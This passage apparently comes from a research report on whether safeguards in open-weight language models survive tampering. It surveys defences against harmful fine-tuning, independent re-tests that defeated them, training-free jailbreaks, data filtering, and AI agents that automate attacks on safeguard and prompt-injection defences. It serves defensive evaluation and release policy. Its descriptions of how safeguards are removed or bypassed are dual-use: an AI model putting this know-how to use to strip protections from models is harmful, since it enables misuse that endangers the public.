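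SEAM fits loosely for a different reason. It is a "self-destructive" defence, designed so that fine-tuning the model on harmful data makes its general abilities collapse. The attacks that beat it did not fine-tune the model, so they do not refute the claim made for it, but they still matter to a developer considering a release.

The table leaves out claims that nobody has re-tested, and any that a researcher attacked without success and never wrote about. The intervals include the time a second team took to become interested, run experiments and write a paper, so the attacks themselves took less time than the table suggests. The four cases show that a claim can fail within months, but we can't use them to estimate how long a typical claim lasts.

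### Fifteen defences of four types

A broader survey, *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), collected fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, ten of them from 2025 or later. The researchers found that the methods, though they look very different, fall into four types according to what the training minimises.

| Type of defence | What the training tries to achieve | Examples | Which ones they tested |
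|---|---|---|---|
| Robust refusal | Refusals survive any small disturbance to the model | Vaccine, VAA, Unlearn-Smooth | All three |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text carry nothing useful | RepNoise | None |
| Look-ahead | The model is still safe, or has become useless, after a simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling | Getting better at harmful tasks makes the model worse at harmless ones | SEAM, SDD | SDD |

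All four types start from an ordinary objective *A(w)*, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well. A robust-refusal defence aims to keep *A(w + δ)* low for every small disturbance *δ* to the weights *w*. Some versions disturb the activations instead. A look-ahead defence adds a penalty based on a simulated attack, as TAR does.

SEAM shows how coupling works. Let *g* be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and *b* the gradient of its error on harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small training step of size *η* to reduce the harmful error changes the harmless error by approximately:

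*−η · (g · b)*

SEAM trains the model until *g* and *b* point in opposite directions. Their product is then negative, which makes the whole expression positive, so each step towards harmful ability removes some harmless ability.

This calculation holds for a small step from the released weights. After a few hundred steps, both the weights and their gradients have changed, and the gradients need not stay opposed. Zloczower and colleagues see the same limit in all four types of defence. Each one prepares the model for small disturbances, for a short simulated attack, or for the activations and gradients it has at the time of the defence. Once the weights are public, nobody can keep an attacker within those bounds.

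The researchers tested six of the fifteen defences on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attack was ordinary fine-tuning, with three passes over 9,000 harmful examples in 3,375 steps. They ran it at three intensities, for a total of 72 runs on defended models, and measured the models at 21 points during the attack. They also attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison. An automated judge rated the usefulness of the models' answers to 1,000 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

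By the end, harmfulness had risen in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest intensity, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference after three passes through the data. Some attacks also left the model more capable. At the same intensity, the harmfulness of Llama 2 with the Vaccine defence rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its score on general questions rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

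Not all 72 rises were large, though, and the smallest was 0.022. One defence, VAA, did hold on one model. VAA gives extra weight in training to the safety examples a model forgets most easily. On Zephyr, a model derived from Mistral, it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069, but it also reduced general ability. Before any attack, Zephyr with VAA scored 0.425 on the general questions, against 0.664 for the undefended version. VAA did less well on Qwen3, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241. Qwen3's general score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly what guessing would achieve on four-option questions, so the model would be of little use to an attacker.

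Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed. Given the re-test of RepNoise and TAR, three runs at different intensities seem like weak evidence that VAA protects Zephyr in general. The researchers say they don't know whether VAA would withstand a longer attack.

Their paper also shows that claims about attacks can change as much as claims about defences. The May 2026 abstract claimed that a single adaptive attack "breaks defenses across all defense mechanisms". The later version's results come from the ordinary attack described above, run for longer. The researchers now state that they tested no information-removal defences, and conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. Anyone who cited the May abstract as proof that every defence fails was relying on an overstated claim, as were readers of the first TAR abstract. However,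 the later result is worse for defenders in one respect, because the successful attack required no knowledge of the defence.

### The most successful of many attacks

Zloczower and colleagues varied the length and intensity of one attack. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues also varied the kind of attack. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack, or about 7,500 runs in total. For each pairing, they kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen by no more than a tenth.

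When the researchers dropped that condition and maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's general score from 59 to 18 percent.

All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74, on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale that Zloczower and colleagues used. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The attacks did not cause all of this harmfulness, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack. A smaller trial suggested that larger models are no more resistant. After harmful fine-tuning, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

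Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a built-in defence, and Hossain and colleagues used the weights released by each defence's developers. TAR did best, with worst-case harmfulness 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But TAR had already reduced the general score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, partly because the model no longer answered in the format the test required. After harmless fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.26 with another defence, CRL, compared with 0.35 without it. CRL made no difference against malicious attacks.

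The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) ended within 0.04 of the undefended baseline on two of those models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, badly damaged the Llama models, and the attacks still made those models harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

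A defence that fails against a strong attack can still reduce harmfulness under a weak one. Hossain and colleagues tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2 percent of the data was harmful. With Booster's settings adjusted for this attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Under the full-strength attack, no version of Booster or TAR in this experiment kept harmfulness below 0.82. A paper on Booster could therefore truthfully report excellent protection against small attacks. Whether that protection is useful to a developer depends on who is likely to tamper with the model. It could help if a company fine-tunes the model on customer messages without noticing that a few are harmful.

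Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured eleven models every 100 steps during fine-tuning on hazardous biology, up to 500 steps. Their reason was that a safeguard which lasts 400 steps is better than one which fails after 50, even if both models end up in the same state. At each step *t* they multiplied safety by capability:

*S(t) · C(t)*

*S* is the share of hazardous-biology questions the model gets wrong, and *C* is its average score on general tests. The final score is the sum of *S* × *C* over the whole run.

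TAR came last, with 0.145. A model that guessed every answer would score roughly 0.19, since it would get about three quarters of the hazardous questions wrong and a quarter of the general ones right. TAR scored lower, apparently because it often failed to give a usable answer to either kind of question. The best of the three defended models used latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. It scored 0.321, against 0.316 for the undefended model in Dahlgren and Muhamed's comparison. That difference is too small to mean much, because each test had only 100 questions and the undefended model came from a slightly newer release of Llama.

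### Attacks that involve no training

Most durability claims concern fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune. Since refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, an attacker may only need to get past the refusal.

Two well-known attacks that involve no training can get harmful requests past TAR and SEAM. The attacks raised the share of these requests that got through from under 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model, the defence and the set of requests. On one set, with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the share rose from 2 to 73 percent with SEAM, from 5 to 26 percent with TAR, and from 13 to 85 percent with ordinary refusal training. TAR therefore still gave some protection, but SEAM gave very little.

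These figures count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked on it. An attacker could manage with far fewer, since ten variants chosen in advance achieved on average 85 percent of the full success rate. Kuo and colleagues trained the protected models themselves instead of using the ones the original teams released, so some of the weakness might be specific to their versions. They then added a training term aimed at these particular attacks, which reduced success by 10 to 20 percent.

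*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar outcome for a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Attacks that involved no training substantially increased how often the model gave harmful answers.

An attacker would naturally try these cheaper attacks before fine-tuning, and a claim about fine-tuning gives no information about whether they would work.

### Thousands of steps or hundreds

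Casper and colleagues write that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. They add that when others do the testing, the best methods withstand only several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens. Where a defence has survived longer, the model has usually lost much of its general knowledge and fluency.

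The gap is smaller than it looks because the comparison sets examples against steps, and a single step normally uses several examples. At eight per step, an attacker gets through 10,000 examples in 1,250 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording supports.

TAR's reversal is easier to measure because its authors stated both their original and revised claims in fine-tuning steps. The drop from 5,000 steps to 500 puts TAR within the range that Casper and colleagues give for the field as a whole.

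The number of training steps is a rough measure because steps differ in how many examples they use and how much they change the weights. It is mainly useful for comparing a defended model with an undefended one when both are attacked in the same way.

### Filtering the training data

The longest-lasting protection on record comes from leaving material out of a model's training. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about hazardous biology removed. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research organisation), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

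Their filter worked in two stages. A program first checked every document against a list of technical terms and passed the more than 90 percent that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model trained on documents labelled by experts then classified the rest as keep or drop. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list had caught, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. Many of these must have been harmless, but removing them did not lower the models' scores on tests unrelated to biology.

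The group also took more care than most with the test. They found that always picking the longest answer on the biology part of WMDP gives a score of 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A middling score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything dangerous. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

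The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models, using 305 million tokens (words and word fragments) of text on the subject over 10,000 steps. They did this four times, twice by adjusting all the weights and twice by low-rank fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best defences applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which had undone RepNoise and TAR, had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if they had never learned the material. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

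Filtering's protection disappears when the attacker supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. They lacked particular facts but could still use information in the prompt, and a person could connect such a model to a search engine. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search engine may not need the model. That is true of a single fact but less clear for a task that requires combining many sources. Casper and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody has compared models with and without the relevant knowledge on such tasks.

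Circuit breaking stopped models from using information supplied in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues combined it with filtering. The combination did best overall, but none of their models, with either method or both, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then put the information in the prompt. To go beyond withholding knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, but they found no convincing benefit, and in some cases the models got better at the exam.

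The main result also calls for caution, because the people who built the filter designed the attacks, and the attacker's text came from the same collection that had supplied the terms for the word list. The models were small, and the researchers deliberately kept training modest, stopping once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the biology exam. A larger model might learn a missing subject from less text, or work more of it out from what the filter let through. Casper and colleagues list both as open questions in a paper that shares its two lead authors with *Deep Ignorance*.

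Evidence from other groups is mixed, and most of it concerns different forms of filtering. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI that one kind of filtering was ineffective in the company's gpt-oss. Developers rarely say how much they filtered or how, so it's hard to tell whether filtering itself failed there or only that version of it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* covers SafeLM, a small model whose developers built safety into the first stage of training. Attacks that involved no further training made it much more likely to give harmful answers. This is not a close re-test of *Deep Ignorance*, because it measured the model's willingness to answer, not its knowledge of one field. TamperBench could test ignorance as well as refusal, but its developers have so far tested only refusal.

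One result from Dahlgren and Muhamed hints that filtering may help. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini ranked first among their eleven models, although it has no special defence and fewer parameters than several of the others. They suggest that its carefully selected and partly synthetic training data might be the reason, but did not test this.

The result in *Deep Ignorance* is stronger than those for TAR and RepNoise because the attacks were longer and there is a clear reason for the protection to last. It still covers only attacks of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, on one subject and in models of one size.

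### Whether AI agents shorten the interval

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own attack. If these attacks can now be automated, someone could re-test a new defence within days of publication instead of months.

*Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents invented attacks. Each agent had a library of more than 30 published methods and a fixed amount of computing power for every trial. It read the earlier results, wrote a new attack program, tested it and repeated the process, with little or no human help. These attacks search for text that, when added to a prompt, makes the model give a chosen reply, and they do not change the model's weights.

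The researchers had agents develop attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI released for detecting harmful messages. The best existing method got past it in just under half of the test cases, while the agents' best method did so in 80 percent. A second target was a model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The best earlier automated method succeeded against it 82 percent of the time, and the agents' best method succeeded every time. The agent behind this method had developed it on unrelated models and had never worked on Meta's.

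That last result fits poorly with the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues, because the attack succeeded without anyone tailoring it to the defence. *Claudini* also cites an earlier test that supports their conclusion better. Agents tried to break 75 published defences for image classifiers, and the best agents succeeded against 75 percent of the defences from practice exercises but only 21 percent of those from real research.

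*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences against instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. It uses a language model to adapt known attacks to each defence, and needs only a small number of queries. Some defences still gave protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model. Such restrictions can help companies that run their own models, but a person who downloads the weights can run them without that system.

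None of these experiments changed a model's weights or measured the time from a claim to its reversal. But re-testing RepNoise and TAR mostly involved rerunning and varying existing code. The agents in *Claudini* did similar work, making most of their progress by combining and tuning existing attacks. Agents could probably do the same for fine-tuning attacks, and a defender could use them before publishing as easily as an attacker could afterwards.

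The agents relied heavily on published work. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 one earlier method instead of the full library, its best attack was much worse, with an error of 2.12 instead of 0.12, even though it could search the internet. It rarely came up with new ideas. This suggests that agents will be quickest to break defences that resemble ones people have already broken. If Zloczower and colleagues are right that fifteen recent methods fall into four types, that includes most current defences.

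## From a defence paper to a release decision

A defence paper reports how certain models fared under certain attacks. A developer deciding whether to release a different model needs to know much more than that, and has to make several assumptions to get there. Written out in full, the argument for release would run roughly like this:

1. The defence withstood the attacks its authors tried.
2. It works equally well in the model to be released.
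3. Real attackers will not exceed the budget used in the tests.
4. The test score tracks real harm.
5. No better attack will appear while copies of the model circulate.

Therefore the release is acceptably safe.

This argument is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any developer. The paper mainly supports premise 1, so the developer has to find support for the other four elsewhere. The argument needs all five premises, so small doubts about each add up. If each premise had a 90 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, there would be a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) that all five were true. At 80 percent each, the chance would be 33 percent.

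A release can be safe even if the argument fails. The model may be too weak to do serious harm or, as Tse and colleagues note, may offer only capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

### The attacks tested and the model tested

A defence paper can be wrong even about the attacks it covers. RepNoise and TAR, for example, failed when other researchers repeated the original attacks with the training examples in a different order. So premise 1 can be false, even though it looks like the safest of the five because it only describes experiments that somebody has already run.

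These may have been mistakes in particular experiments, which researchers now know how to avoid. A team that repeats every attack with several random seeds and uses standard training software can establish premise 1 for a stated set of attacks. TAR's revised claim about 500 steps may well be an example. But a narrower claim makes the release decision depend more on premise 3, because a developer relying on resistance to 500 steps instead of 5,000 has to believe that attackers will stop at 500.

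Premise 2 is a problem because researchers usually test defences on small models, often with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Defences do not carry over reliably even between models of similar size. Booster protected Qwen3-8B well when Hossain and colleagues tuned it against a weak attack, but it only cut harmfulness on Llama-3-8B from 0.56 to 0.41.

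A similar inconsistency appeared in models without any special defence. Qwen3 models that had been through instruction and safety training were slightly harder to make harmful than their raw versions. For Llama 3, the raw versions were harder to make harmful.

In a small trial, larger models were no more resistant to tampering than smaller ones, and a safeguard failure may matter more in a large model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

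Even safeguard tests on a developer's own previous model are an uncertain guide to its next one. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from later training. Z.AI wrote in the model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 completed 29 within the shorter of two time limits and GLM-5.3 completed 105. A test of safeguards on GLM-5.2 would therefore have involved a model much less capable of hacking.

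The obvious remedy is for the developer to apply the defence to its own model and then attack the result. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting a defence's settings for each model reduced the damage to general ability in five cases out of six. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A developer that does this has a good answer to the objection, but it is then relying on evidence from its own experiment and taking only the method from the published paper.

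### What an attack costs

Premise 3 requires attackers to stay within the tested budget, and there is little reason to expect them to. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running such an attack "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". If 1,000 steps cost $20, an attacker could run 10,000 for $200.

Attacks on the largest models cost more. The computation in a training step grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use, so an attack that costs $50 on a model with 7 billion weights might cost about $5,000 on one that uses a hundred times as many. The attacker also needs enough hardware to hold the model and someone who knows how to run it. For these reasons, Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added misuse risk from frontier open-weight models. However, $5,000 would not stop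 a criminal group or a government.

Attackers may also lack training data, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether obtaining it is a meaningful bottleneck. The answer probably depends on what the safeguard does. A shortage would hardly affect an attack on refusal training, because a few examples are enough. Tse and colleagues cite a finding that the attacker can prompt the protected model to write them. A shortage could slow an attack on a filtered model, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model that never learned a subject cannot supply the missing material.

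As for skill, Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with public software.
- Professional teams can retrain all the weights and build systems around the model.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and money comparable to the developer's own.

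A safeguard that stopped the first two groups would stop most of the people who download a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models release decisions mathematically, makes a good case for safeguards that experts can remove. It compares two open releases of the same model, one with default safeguards and one without. If the two are otherwise equal in their benefits and in the cost of being irreversible, the release with safeguards is better when:

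*δ · m > β · f · d*

Here *m* is the amount of opportunistic misuse and *δ* is the share of it that the safeguards deter. *d* is how far the model reaches people who use it for defence, *f* is the friction that safeguards cause them, and *β* is the weight given to the resulting loss. Safeguards that deter many casual wrongdoers and rarely obstruct security researchers are therefore worth including, even if an expert can remove them.

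Deterring some attackers is a reason to add safeguards to a model that the developer has other grounds for releasing. It does not support premise 3, because the attackers who matter most for severe harm are the least likely to be deterred. The deterrent also weakens once somebody publishes a copy with the safeguards removed. A developer cannot release weights to the first two groups and withhold them from the others.

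### From a test score to real harm

Premise 4 holds only if a defended model that does badly on a test of hazardous knowledge is actually less useful to someone planning harm. Qi and colleagues found that scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice exam used to test TAR, can be unrelated to whether a model has lost the knowledge. Changing only the question format raised the first TAR model's score.

Scores can also exaggerate danger. TamperBench's harmfulness score is higher for answers that comply with the request and are specific and convincing, so an answer can score highly and still be wrong. When tampering raised a model's score on this test, its scores on three other harmfulness tests tended to rise too, but the correlations were only 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations compare the tests with each other, so they don't show how well any of the scores predicts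 actual harm.

Even a perfect measure of what a model can do would leave out much of what determines harm. Tse and colleagues consider four things together: the environment in which people use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the result. For example, a model's knowledge of dangerous DNA sequences is less useful to an attacker if companies that make DNA to order check each request. As such conditions change, the same model could be acceptably safe one year and too dangerous another, even if its test score stays the same.

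A defender of premise 4 can fairly say that researchers need some stand-in for harm, since they can't validate an exam by asking people to build weapons. There are also better stand-ins than multiple-choice questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes August 2025 results from a biology test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to omit. The best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

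Tests of hacking can come closer to the real activity, because a program either breaks into a test system or it doesn't. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises an Anthropic test of this kind that used known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release, did so in 56.

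Premise 4 is therefore easier to defend for hacking than for biology. But a developer would need to tamper with its own model and then run these more realistic tests on it, because the RepNoise and TAR papers did not include any.

### As long as copies circulate

Premise 5 is about attacks that do not exist yet, so no test before release can establish it. Suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance that somebody publishes an attack that defeats a given safeguard. The chance that the safeguard survives five years is then 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The 20 percent figure is invented and probably too low, given how many defences have failed within a year.

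The best reply is that a safeguard only has to last until the model's capabilities are no longer a serious threat. Leading open models trail the best closed ones by months, so a capability that is alarming at release may be ordinary a year later, by which time defenders have had a chance to prepare. This argument is plausible for hacking, because people can repair software. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, and Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. The argument is less convincing for biology, because instructions for making a dangerous pathogen remain dangerous even when newer models can also give them.

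The reply also assumes that attackers would soon have had an equivalent model anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* shows why this needs checking separately for attackers and defenders. In one of its examples, defenders find substitutes for a withheld model much faster than attackers do. Releasing the model then adds 0.82 units of capability for attackers over the period considered, about 3.7 times the 0.22 units it adds for defenders. The figures are hypothetical, but the attackers gain more because they had fewer alternatives.

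If every developer reasons that others will release something similar, risk can also build up without anyone feeling responsible for it. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

### How much a passed test should change a developer's mind

A developer reading about a new defence has to judge how likely it is to be durable, meaning able to withstand the attacks it faces after release. That likelihood depends on how often fragile defences pass the same tests. The following example uses invented numbers.

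Suppose that 10 percent of new defences are durable, and that 95 percent of durable defences and 70 percent of fragile ones pass their authors' own tests. Out of 1,000 new defences, 100 are durable, and 95 of those pass. The other 900 are fragile, and 630 of those pass. Of the 725 defences that pass, about 13 percent are durable. A successful paper therefore raises the probability that a defence is durable only slightly, from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

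Suppose an independent team then tests the 725 defences that passed, and 90 percent of the durable ones and 10 percent of the fragile ones pass its tests. That leaves about 86 durable and 63 fragile defences, so the probability that a defence which passed both tests is durable is about 58 percent. If it passed the first test and failed the second, the probability is below 2 percent.

The calculation is easier to adapt when written as odds, the chance that a defence is durable divided by the chance that it is fragile:

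*odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of durable defences ÷ pass rate of fragile ones)*

The starting odds that a defence is durable are 1 to 9. Passing the authors' test multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, and passing the independent test multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9. Passing the independent test is much stronger evidence because most fragile defences fail it. If every durable defence passed the authors' test, the probability that a defence that passes it is durable would rise only from 13.1 to 13.7 percent.

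| Inputs | Durable after the authors' test | Durable after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 13% | 58% |
| 30% of new defences are durable | 37% | 84% |
| 2% of new defences are durable | 3% | 20% |
| Authors' tests pass only 20% of fragile defences | 35% | 83% |
| Independent tests pass 50% of fragile defences | 13% | 21% |

Nobody knows the true starting rate. Most re-tested defences have failed, but researchers chose which ones to re-test. If a developer thinks 10 percent is too pessimistic and uses 30 percent instead, passing the defence paper's own test alone still leaves the defence more likely to be fragile than durable.

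The example also assumes that the two teams make different mistakes. If the second team only reruns the first team's attacks with the same code, most of the fragile defences that passed the first test will also pass the second. In the extreme case, the second test adds no information and the probability stays at 13 percent.

Whether 58 percent is enough depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the defence is durable, *B* the net benefit of releasing the model if it is, and *L* the net loss if it is not. On average, releasing does more good than harm when:

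*p · B > (1 − p) · L*

At 13 percent, the loss would have to be less than about 0.15 times the benefit, while at 58 percent it could be as large as 1.36 times. A developer whose model could help someone cause mass casualties would presumably put the loss much higher, so even a defence that had passed an independent test would not justify the release by itself.

### Whether developers have used the argument

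No developer appears to have publicly given tamper resistance as its reason for releasing a model's weights. Such a statement may exist in a little-noticed document, and a developer could also rely on a defence privately. But the argument above is so far a concern about what could happen rather than about a known release.

The closest thing to a systematic check is a survey by Casper and colleagues of what developers report. Using Hugging Face download figures from 15 October 2025, they took the ten most downloaded organisations that had released foundation models that year and examined the documentation of each one's most downloaded model or model family. The models included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3.

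None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, reported tampering tests. Six mentioned removing unsafe material from training data, sometimes in only a few sentences, and some of those accounts concerned later stages of training. Casper and colleagues also found no mention of tamper-resistant training or tampering tests for several image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes.

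The researchers caution that a developer may have used a technique without documenting it. Their survey also stops in October 2025, so it does not cover tests that developers have reported since. Within those limits, the survey makes it unlikely that many developers publicly relied on tamper resistance, because a developer justifying a release with a durable safeguard would have good reason to mention it.

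The nearest real case is GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI warned on 14 August 2026 that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners tried the model first, and API access followed.

Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. The company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report from the next day. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

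According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company had also described several layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone reassured by the full list would have overestimated the protection in the released model.

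A month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not work against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The comparison is uneven because Anthropic is a competitor and can surround its closed models with filters, but a bypass rate of at least 64 percent is high even without the comparison.

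Z.AI does not seem to have claimed that its refusal training would survive tampering, so this was not the reversal of a durability claim. The model card reports the hacking scores but describes no safeguards or tampering tests. The case is still an example of a developer citing safety evaluations when it released a dangerous model, without stating in the model card what they covered. In November 2026, Z.AI co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, under which developers should treat testing for dangerous capabilities under malicious fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights.

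### Missing tests and weak tests

On this evidence, one could argue that fragile defences are a minor problem compared with the absence of safeguards and tests. Nobody needs to defeat a tamper-resistant safeguard in a model that rarely refuses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards allowed the model to help develop software exploits. A malicious user could have got that help without changing the weights.

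Commercial incentives also support this view. Casper and colleagues observe that companies have limited reasons to invest in safeguards for open models. Research on these safeguards is risky and offers limited reward, because any safeguard will resist tampering only up to a point. A company that expects no benefit from tamper resistance is unlikely to adopt it, let alone trust it too much.

The opposing view is that developers have not yet needed to argue that their safeguards would last, but soon will. A developer can release a weak model without making that argument, but more people will ask for it as models become more dangerous. Tse and colleagues propose a middle category of models whose risks are tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take specific measures. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a tiered approach to releasing open weights, recommends tying release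 decisions to "concrete, testable safety criteria" and safeguards that work outside ideal conditions.

These demands are sensible, but they would give the developer of a dangerous model a strong reason to adopt a published defence and report that it passed. Casper and colleagues already see a risk that, without common tests, developers will be rewarded for superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

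For now, the first view has better support. The survey and the GLM-5.3 release have already happened, while growing reliance on weak defences is a forecast. But a poor remedy for the first problem could cause the second. If a rule only required developers to run some tampering test of their own, and those tests were as lenient as the paper's own tests in the example, a pass would raise the probability that a defence is durable from 10 to 13 percent, and many readers would take it to mean far more. A failure would lower the probability from 10 to about 2 percent, so even lenient tests would be worth requiring if developers had to publish the failures.

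## Why durability tends to be overstated

Honest researchers can still overstate a defence's durability, because most mistakes in running an attack make the attack weaker, and a failed attack looks the same as a working defence. For example, the software fault that gave TAR's test attacks familiar data orders made the defence look stronger than it was. A mistake that made a good defence look broken would probably get more scrutiny, because the defence's developers would want to know what had gone wrong.

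*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on attacking and defending language models, explains why it is easy to test a defense with a weak attack by accident. Someone testing an image classifier has to check that following the gradient through the pixels leads to adversarial examples, whereas someone testing a model meant to resist fine-tuning has to follow the gradient through the weights, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions. The second tester also has many more settings to choose, and a mistake in any of them can weaken the attack.

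The difficulty of testing would often lead even a disinterested tester to overrate a defence. Incentives also affect how long people keep looking for an attack that works. There is less evidence about incentives, and much of it is inference.

### What authors gain from a defence that holds

Researchers who develop a defence usually choose the attacks that test it. Tamirisa and colleagues report that they settled on many of their 28 attacks on TAR during early experiments and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions. They also proposed measuring progress by the number and strength of the existing attacks that a defence survives.

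Fixing each hole and checking that it stays fixed is sensible engineering. But because the developers could adjust the method whenever an attack in their collection succeeded, the finished version was likely to do well against that collection. It could do much worse against attacks they had not thought of. An independent team has not tuned the method against its own attacks, which is one reason its tests are more informative.

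It is harder to document why researchers stop looking for attacks that break their own defences. A new defence that works is presumably easier to publish than one its inventors have broken. Another month of attacks might leave them without a publishable paper. If the defence survived, their claim would be better supported, but few readers could tell it from a weaker one. This is an inference from how academic publishing works, and neither the RepNoise team nor the TAR team describes reasoning this way.

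Some evidence suggests that candour puts researchers at a disadvantage. Rosati and colleagues disclosed the limits of RepNoise. When Tamirisa and colleagues compared RepNoise with their own method, TAR, they wrote that Rosati and colleagues had acknowledged "highly limited robustness" and added that their own experiments confirmed this. The criticism was fair, but Rosati and colleagues would not have given a competitor this advantage if they had been less frank. Tamirisa and colleagues also disclosed the two low-rank attacks that defeated TAR, though they could have left them out.

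### How an average hides a failure

The main results table in the first TAR paper gave one score for each subject, averaged over all 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that many of these attacks were similar. For biology, 20 of them fine-tuned the model on the same collection of text with different settings, and the other eight used three other collections. The low-rank attacks that defeated TAR made up only two of the 28.

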